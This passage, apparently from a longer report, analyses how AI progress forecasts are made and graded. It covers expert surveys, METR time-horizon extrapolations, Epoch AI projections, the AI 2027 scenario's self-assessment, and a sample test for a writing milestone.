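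The 2028 goal could run into the same problem. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described a system that handles entire research projects autonomously. In September 2026, Kahn described one that sets its own questions and runs experiments with less human input. OpenAI described a researcher working under human supervision. A system could meet OpenAI's description and fall well short of Harvey's, so the date will be much more useful as a forecast if OpenAI commits to one definition and an outside judge before March 2028.

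## Surveys that ask researchers for the year of each milestone

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI collects dates from hundreds or thousands of researchers. Very few of them could bring a milestone forward on their own, whereas company targets come from people who can influence the result. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It has kept almost all the questions the same to track how the answers change.

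AI Impacts invites researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals to take its surveys. It drew them from two conferences until 2023, when it expanded to six venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page on the newest round, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. About 17% of the people it contacted in 2022 took part. In 2023 it contacted around 20,000 researchers and 15% responded, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The report on the 2024 round did not come out until September 2026.

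Most of the questions about dates concern single tasks, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded AI labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to.

That is an even looser standard than a single demonstration, because a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. If a system first does a task in September 2026, the task was feasible by then and perhaps a year earlier. Accurate survey dates should therefore fall slightly before the first demonstrations, and a survey date that falls after one was too late by at least the time between them.

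### From three answers to one date

Each respondent in 2023 answered questions about four of the 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents how likely each task was to be feasible by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. It asked the others how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each version produces three pairs of a year and a probability.

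AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. On the fitted curve, the probability starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100%, sometimes very slowly. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale, so it usually can't match all three pairs exactly.

The last step is to average the curves. If F₁(t) is the probability that the first respondent's curve gives for year t, the combined forecast from n respondents is

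F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the date that AI Impacts reports is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher gives a task a 50% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and another gives it 5% and 10%. The averages are 27.5% for 2030 and 50% for 2040, so the combined date is 2040. The first researcher's own even-odds date is ten years earlier, and the second's is some time after 2040.

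People often call this combined date the survey's median, but it can differ from the middle respondent's answer. Combining the answers this way also gives a large sceptical minority a lot of influence. If two in five respondents think AI has almost no chance of doing a task for decades, the other three must put the chance at 83% on average before the combined curve reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method cannot represent a researcher who thinks a task may never be feasible. Probabilities beyond the last year in the questions also have to be extrapolated from the curve. Respondents who received fixed years in 2023 were usually asked about 2033, 2043 and 2073, so a combined date later than 2073 depends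 partly on the shape of curve that AI Impacts chose.

Researchers were no closer to agreement in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues drew a narrower confidence interval around the average in 2023, but they warned that this was because the survey had more respondents.

### The milestones closest to writing and coding

The survey includes several tasks that resemble cells in the Sequoia chart. These are the approximate dates by which the researchers gave an even chance, with the mathematics task added for comparison:

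| Task | Round | Even chance by | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python program from a specification and examples | 2022 | 2027 | Feasible by 2024 at the latest |
| The same Python task | 2023 | 2025 | Feasible by 2024 at the latest |
| New song that could pass for a hit artist's work | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Date still ahead |
| Payment website built from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Date still ahead |
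| Famous unsolved mathematics problem | 2024 | 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

Both 2028 dates come from the 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first reported in a preprint. Researchers saw the payment website as something an AI system would build alone, so it is much closer to Sequoia's "text to product" than the Python task is. Google's agents had produced a simple operating system by May 2026, so 2028 looks more likely to be too late than too early.

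The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected a five-year wait for AI that could write simple Python programs, which was too long. Copilot was already writing a large share of some programmers' code that year, though suggesting lines to a programmer is easier than writing a whole program to a specification.

Two tasks involve longer writing: a good high-school history essay and fiction that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list. Grace and colleagues plotted both on an axis running from 2025 to 2035, well ahead of tasks such as publishable mathematical theorems. Bestseller status is a poor measure of writing quality because sales also depend on publishers, publicity and whether readers will buy a book by a machine. A system could therefore write at that level for years without anyone being able to confirm it.

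None of the 39 tasks involves generating a picture or video from a written description. The closest is constructing a video of a scene from a new angle, and the many game tasks involve playing games rather than creating them. The survey is therefore of little use for checking half of the Sequoia chart.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which ChatGPT appeared, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for 11. The dates moved one year earlier on average, and because the surveys were more than a year apart, the average predicted wait fell by over two years.

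More surprisingly, 15 of the 18 tasks that researchers had dated in 2016 got later dates in the newer rounds, and only three got earlier ones. McKinsey's experts moved their dates earlier over almost the same period. The AI researchers had much less need to do so, because in 2016 they already expected AI to manage most of their tasks within a couple of decades.

### All tasks and all occupations

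AI Impacts also asks when machines will outperform people at everything, using one version of the question for every task and another for every occupation. In both versions, unaided machines must do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

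| Round | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation too, or come very close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ so much.

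They suggest a few possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. The effect of these earlier questions seems the more promising explanation, because someone who has just pictured a job that is hard to automate has a particular obstacle in mind, whereas "every task" is abstract enough to answer without picturing any. AI Impacts hasn't tested this by running the survey without the earlier questions.

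The gap is also much smaller for early dates. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance that it could do every occupation by 2037, a gap of ten years. The gap widens to 69 years at the 50% mark, but the later date, 2116, is well past 2073 and so depends partly on the fitted curves.

The forecasts also depend on whether respondents are given fixed years or fixed probabilities. In the 2023 round, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task at about 2040 (17 years away), while those given fixed years put it at about 2057 (34 years away). The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, so it would have changed if AI Impacts had split the respondents in a different proportion. Sarma and colleagues put the usual effect of such framing at ten to 15 years, a little less than the 17-year difference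 here.

Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate without asking for a date. They asked researchers how far their own area had advanced toward human-level performance since they began working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for every task and far below the 93 years for every occupation. This method assumes steady progress, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

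Because the wording has such a large effect, the change between rounds is more informative than any single date. In 2022, the combined forecast put AI doing every task 37 years away. A year later, even the group that gave later answers put it 34 years away. With unchanged wording, the forecast date also moved 13 years earlier for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, which also had a milestone for a bestselling novel. According to *2022 ai expert survey results*, the 2019 survey changed many of the questions and definitions, so most of its answers aren't directly comparable with those from 2016 or 2022. A member of the 2019 team replied that people who had taken part in 2016 got their original questions again, word for word.

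### The mathematics forecast

In December 2024, the researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The figure appears in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of several groups' forecasts. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

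The researchers had expected a wait of nearly 30 years, but OpenAI's solution came after 21 months. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, which makes it difficult to attribute the miss to luck on one question rather than poor calibration.

Todd had made a similar mistake, giving such a result a 7% chance by December 2027 despite being more optimistic about AI than most forecasters. One reason was that Todd expected new insights to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. This is close to Frey and Osborne's argument that AI recombines existing work, and many of the surveyed researchers may have relied on similar reasoning. In mathematics the distinction mattered much less than they thought, perhaps because a machine can check a proof even if it is new.

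The predicted order of the milestones was also wrong. Grace and colleagues plotted the 2023 forecasts on two time axes. A Millennium Prize Problem was among the most distant tasks, on the longer axis with surgery and wiring a house, while the payment website, the school essay and folding laundry were on the shorter one. OpenAI published its mathematics solution before the date forecast for the payment website. Humanoid robots that run for a few hours on a charge are probably still a long way from wiring houses.

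The two rounds are also in some tension. The 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2047, presumably including mathematical research. A year later, the date given for solving a Millennium Prize Problem was 2054. Few people would expect machines better and cheaper than every mathematician to need another seven years to solve one. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, though, since machines could outperform human mathematicians and still fail at a problem that defeats everyone.

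### Who answers

The most common complaint about the survey is self-selection. Only 15% of those invited replied, and they might differ from the rest. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 round, thought this bias was so serious that the results should barely change anyone's view of what AI researchers think about risk. The commenter also questioned whether such results justified the $138,000 that respondents appeared to have been paid.

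To reduce this problem, AI Impacts paid people $50 each, sent reminders and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It argues that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey with so many invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. In the AI Impacts survey, 95% of the people who answered any question reached the last page.

Another worry was that the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization known for warning about AI, had attracted people who shared its views. In 2022, AI Impacts tried several combinations of logos and affiliations, including none at all, and found no systematic difference, with 8% to 9% of people replying to each before reminders. AI Impacts acknowledges that this wasn't a careful experiment. Different logos could also have attracted different people even though the response rates were similar.

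Most of this argument concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, where the replies to it are also strongest. AI Impacts found the same median risk of 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, but that doesn't directly test the dates. The best evidence on dates is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected human-level machines sooner. A representative sample would therefore probably have given slightly earlier dates.

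Self-selection also can't easily explain the error in the mathematics forecast. If enthusiasts had been more likely to answer, their responses would have made the forecast earlier, yet it was still decades too late.

### What researchers know about the future

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research but may have no special skill at forecasting. A researcher who knows why a model fails today may not know how soon someone will fix it, because that also depends on spending, hardware and what companies choose to build. AI Impacts adds that individual answers vary so widely that most must be quite inaccurate, although the group's combined judgement could still be good.

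Averaging forecasts helps when some people are too early and others too late, but it doesn't remove an error that most of them share. The group that expected a mathematical breakthrough in 2054 probably shared such an error, and a larger sample would only have measured the group's belief more precisely.

AI Impacts also defends the survey by arguing that governments and companies have to make guesses about AI, and that if they don't ask researchers, they rely on unwritten assumptions. It recommends treating the dates as rough estimates and doing more careful work on whatever they suggest. This is a good reason to run the survey and to notice when thousands of researchers bring their forecasts forward by 13 years in a single round, but a much weaker reason to plan around 2047.

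### Tasks that AI could already do

AI Impacts kept all the old tasks in the newer rounds, even those that AI might already have achieved, so that changes over time would be easier to follow. Removing tasks that seemed finished would also have required Grace and colleagues to decide vague cases, such as how good an essay must be to count as good.

Some of the dates aren't really forecasts. In 2023 the researchers gave 2025 as the date for the simple Python task, although systems could arguably do it already. A respondent who gives a future date for something already possible may have missed a recent result, or may be reading the task more strictly than its wording requires. Readers can't tell which from the combined figure.

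The curve fitting makes this worse. A gamma curve gives no probability to dates before the survey, so the 2023 round will give a date after October 2023 even for a task that AI mastered in 2021. If the researchers surveyed in 2016 had correctly predicted 2021, the new date would look like a delay. Some of the 15 tasks whose dates moved later after 2016 may have moved for this reason, and the rest because the 2016 researchers were too optimistic. Separating the two would require judging whether and when AI first managed each task.

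Asking about a benchmark avoids much of the difficulty, because respondents can see the current score before they answer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does this for some questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030.

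## Timelines built from trend lines and dated scenarios

The panel's experts could see a benchmark's current score but had to judge where it would go next. Trend extrapolation replaces much of that judgement with a calculation. The forecaster chooses a measure that has been rising, fits a growth curve to past results, extends the curve and finds the year it crosses a chosen level. People can still disagree about which measure and curve to use, and what level would count as, say, finished software.

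### How METR times a task

Many forecasts of AI coding start from METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, so it measures the task's difficulty rather than the AI's running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a collection of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timing, it may use an expert's estimate. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* adds that people were paid extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours.

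An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because the agent has to succeed more often.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

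The people METR times also come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project might finish much sooner. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do an employee's day of work, which makes Sequoia's forecast of a full day's work by 2028 harder to check.

### One trend, two doubling times

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between ten and eleven doublings in six years.

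Later estimates suggested faster growth. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, put it at about 196 days over the whole record, but 89 days since 2024.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks, so February is a better starting point for a projection than any later month. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is

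H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

December 2030 is 58 months after February 2026. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the slower and faster trends give:

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings by December 2030 | 8.3 | 14.5 |
| 50% horizon in December 2030 | 3,700 hours, or almost 2 working years | 280,000 hours, or about 140 working years |
| Horizon reaches one working month | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |

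The two trends reach one-month tasks only a year apart, but the task lengths they project for 2030 differ by a factor of about 75. The larger figure may be meaningless, because METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, and few projects that would take one person 140 years meet that condition.

The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so even if the doubling time were known exactly, the predicted date of any later milestone would span about 15 months on the faster trend and about two years on the slower one.

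Time horizons vary with the tasks used to measure them. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate set of measurements, has a doubling time of 4.8 months, fairly close to METR's recent trend, but puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy to check, and two to three times shorter on typical tasks inside a company. The gap between those two kinds of software work is about 50-fold, or nearly two years of progress at a doubling every four months, and a milestone defined only as "code" could refer to either.

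### Why percentages mislead

Most benchmarks report a percentage of tasks solved, which can't keep doubling. It also makes early progress look smaller than it is. A rise from 2% to 4% seems trivial beside a rise from 10% to 20%, because the second adds five times as many percentage points. Forecasters can compare the two on a scale of log-odds. For a success rate p, this is the natural logarithm of the odds:

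ln(p / (1 − p))

A system with a 2% success rate has one success for every 49 failures. At 4% it has one for every 24, a gain of 0.71 in log-odds. Going from 10% to 20% improves the odds from one success for every nine failures to one for every four, a similar gain of 0.81. A rise from 50% to 52% adds as many percentage points as the rise from 2% to 4%, but only 0.08 in log-odds.

If ability grows steadily in log-odds, the percentage score will stay near zero at first, climb quickly through the middle and flatten near 100%. A straight line fitted to the early percentages will then predict high scores too late, and one fitted to the middle will predict the last few points too early. Plotting log-odds straightens this curve, though real progress may not be steady on that scale either. It also doesn't correct for errors in the test. If 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys, scores will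 level off at about 95% even for a perfect system.

### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extended trends in the resources that go into AI and in its benchmark scores. Computing power for the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Extending the fourfold rate for five years, Epoch AI projected that the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the computing power of those in 2025.

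Epoch AI projected from benchmark trends that AI would solve SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing software, in 2026. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take people hours, would follow in 2027, and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath perhaps as early as 2027. AI would answer open-ended questions about biology by 2030, though with large uncertainty. Epoch AI presented these dates as a baseline for tasks on which AI was already improving, and declined to give a date for general intelligence.

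AI exceeded this forecast first in mathematics. Epoch AI thought it plausible that AI would prove a substantial new theorem without help before 2030, though it cited this as an example of a task on which larger models had shown little improvement. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came about a year later. Epoch AI had also expected that a system able to solve FrontierMath might help mathematicians by sketching arguments and formalizing proofs, as coding assistants help programmers. AI was producing major results of its own before 2027, the date forecast for the benchmark.

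Extrapolation could not have given a better date for this. When every system fails at a task, there is no trend to extend, and the first success can come without any earlier improvement in the results.

The software projections look accurate or somewhat too slow. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark, was 81% at the end of 2025. METR's tasks include some from RE-Bench, and by January 2026 METR had relatively few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do. AI is therefore probably ahead of the projected 2027 date for research engineering.

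The growth in computing power is harder to confirm. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that by early 2026 no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but they stressed that this estimate was extremely uncertain. If they were right, AI's abilities met or beat the projections even though computing power, which was supposed to drive the improvement, fell behind. Epoch AI had said that capabilities could improve faster than it predicted if computing power was not the bottleneck.

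### A scenario with dates

Unlike a trend line, which describes one quantity, a dated scenario combines many into one story, in which progress on one can speed up another. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells such a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Unreliable personal assistants appear in mid-2025, and the company then builds AI that helps with AI research. Systems that outperform the best human programmers arrive in March 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, follows by the end of that year.

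Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, war games and comments from experts. The scenario includes figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power that readers can check as the dates pass.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, meaning they put most of the probability after 2027. Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer, for example, was 2030. Many people nonetheless took 2027 as the date the authors expected.

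A scenario written by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step also tends to move too fast. Suppose a project has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. Three months is the most likely length for each step, so the scenario would last 15 months. But all five steps take three months only about 8% of the time. The most likely total, which is also the median, is 27 months.

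### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 0.5, for example, means progress was half as fast as in the scenario.

Their worst surprise on a benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% when they made the prediction, and they expected 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The scenario therefore called for a gain of 13 points, and AI delivered 2.5:

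(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 0.19

The same calculation in log-odds gives 0.16, so the prediction was wrong on that scale too. The year-end score of 81% was still below the level forecast for mid-2025. But the prediction covered only a few months, so one strong release in that time would have changed the multiplier greatly.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario had companies at that level in June.

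The result for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is graded. In the April 2025 model, a central path led to superhuman programmers in March 2027, and METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of that path. However, the published graph contained an error and showed a steeper path, and the horizon grew at only 0.66 times that pace. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for the forecast, since readers saw that graph in 2025, but 1.04 is better evidence of whether the underlying model was good.

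Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. Their averages ranged from 58% to 66% when they combined the predictions by category. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want one subject to dominate, particularly as they were most uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power. Combining by category was reasonable and lowered their score, but it also means that a single bad prediction in a small category can count for more than several good ones about computing.

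In AI 2027, the final surge from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by the 0.65 multiplier stretches the schedule to 32 and 51 months, so the surge would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the surge moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

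A score of 65% means progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland had expected. The scenario's superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. Lifland's median was in 2030, 57 to 68 months after publication, which implies a steady pace of only 34% to 40% of the scenario's.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. They had predicted that assistants would be able to order food or edit a spreadsheet but would struggle to find regular users, and that coding agents would work more like employees. Such descriptions leave room for generous grading, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions. They did mark down the prediction that one American company would lead the others by three to nine months, because they put the real gap between the top companies at zero to two months.

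### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In July 2026 the two authors added a note that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method.

The rise from 65% doesn't show that AI progress sped up by the same amount, because the list of predictions had changed. The list no longer included the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted, and it also left out the computing predictions for late 2025.

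Some misses don't fit a pace multiplier. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. By August the authors had seen no sign of this. A multiplier of 0.75 would imply that it was only a few months late, but it may never happen.

In the same update they tried a different extrapolation, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. A speed-up of 2 means programmers work twice as fast, so the part AI adds is 1. Kokotajlo assumed that this added part doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The added part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

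The weak point is the starting value. Estimates ranged from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's employees. METR itself thought its figure was too low, and the employees may have overrated their tools. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions unchanged, a starting value of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and 4 gives autumn 2027.

The paper reports that this method, time horizons and company revenue all led to similar dates, and treats the agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign. The inputs to all three were guesses, however, so the methods could easily share a mistake.

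In November 2026, new evidence suggested that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI's help, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. These forecasters all now expected that in 2027 a company would prefer AI researchers to an entire human research staff, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

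The multiplier for research speed had been one of the scenario's lowest scores in February, at 17%. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Growth from that lower starting point was still fairly quick.

The November evidence is also weaker than the change in forecasts suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Most of the data came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Being five months ahead on one measure at one company is not enough to reassess the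 whole scenario.

### When the trend changes

METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data for 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which eventually rises faster than an exponential. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, is harder to rule out because its early part looks exponential. METR found that small differences in the data could put the ceiling almost anywhere, so past measurements can support a growth rate without showing when that growth will end.

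Extrapolating a trend can also underestimate progress. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered the forecast much too conservative.

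The AI Futures Project soon revised its own assumptions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. His date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At the new doubling time, lowering the required horizon alone would bring the date forward by about six months, and he did not derive the one-year figure from a measurement.

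Progress may also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the 2026 data, argues that companies sped up progress by spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budget, they can't keep increasing it as quickly. The commentary predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

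An older forecast by Cotra failed for a related reason. Cotra estimated when developers could afford the computing power for human-level AI, and was fairly accurate about spending and hardware prices. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%, according to a retrospective that a commenter quoted under the AI 2027 grading. Over five years, 30% annual growth compounds to less than a fourfold gain, while 200% compounds to a 243-fold gain.

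### When the benchmark wears out

As models solve more of METR's tasks, their estimated time horizons depend increasingly on the few hard ones left. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut equals only about six weeks of progress, which makes it a smaller problem than the wide confidence intervals.

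METR replaced the ageing test with a broader one in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities used in AI research were still improving quickly but getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are much longer, and some depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

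Exponential growth on tasks that can be checked automatically is therefore weak evidence for a timeline's forecasts about other tasks. Writing essays and making pictures are more like the new judgement tasks than like repairing a program, and no one has a long record of results on those tasks to extrapolate from.

### What the public record can support

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. It covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Predicting ability from computing power requires measures of both for the same system, but only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. Companies had stopped disclosing enough about their closed models, and METR had measured none of the 35 systems whose weights are public. Disclosure also varies with the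 developer and the date, so the gaps are not random.

METR's measurements supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results, or 73%. Costa doesn't fault METR for this, but results from the same tasks and methods can share the same error, so these 52 are not independent confirmations of a trend.

Changing the test can also change the trend. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and new task sets, and found that a doubling on the old set corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one. When METR switched sets, its own estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell by a similar proportion, from 109 days to 89. Some of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 therefore came from the new test. The new set may well be more accurate, but a forecaster who combines old and new results without adjusting them will mistake some of the effect of the new test for faster progress.

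The choice of scale also affects Costa's comparison of six systems' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with their scores on a harder successor. Gains on the two tests were about equal in log-odds, but the successor's gains looked 31% larger on a plain percentage scale. Six or seven systems are too few to settle such questions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference between two versions of a test would take about 23 to 31 systems measured on both.

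## How to score a dated sequence of milestones

Lifland and Kokotajlo could calculate a pace multiplier for AI 2027 because many of its predictions were numbers. The cells of a chart like Sequoia's are phrases, so a grader must first turn each one into a test. The grader then decides whether and when AI passed each test, and scores the dates and the order of the milestones separately.

### Step 1: write the test

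Sequoia's 2030 text cell predicts final drafts better than professional writers'. An invented resolution criterion for it might read:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Deadline | The public can use the system by 31 December 2030, though the test may take place later |
| Comparison group | 100 people drawn at random from those who earned most of their income from writing in the past three years |
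| Task and length | 300 articles of 1,500 to 2,500 words, three from each writer, with the AI working from the same briefs and sources |
| Cost | No more per article than the writer's fee |
| Human help | The brief only: nobody edits the AI's draft or picks the best of several |
| Judges | Three editors who buy such articles and don't know who or what wrote them |
| Threshold | A majority of the editors prefers the AI's article in at least 170 of the 300 pairs |

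If the two sets of articles were equally good and the pairs were independent, the AI would reach 170 wins by chance a little over 1% of the time.

Drawing the writers from prize winners would make the milestone much harder, and letting an editor choose among 20 drafts would make it easier. Either could be a fair reading of the chart, but the grader has to pick one before seeing any results. Costa adds that testers should specify the expertise of the people in a human baseline, give them the same tools and time as the AI, and record any exclusions. The criterion should also specify the judges, because different language models can give the same answers different scores.

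Test conditions can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. With an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. A forecast of "90% by the end of 2026" that didn't name the setup would be right by the second result and wrong by the first.

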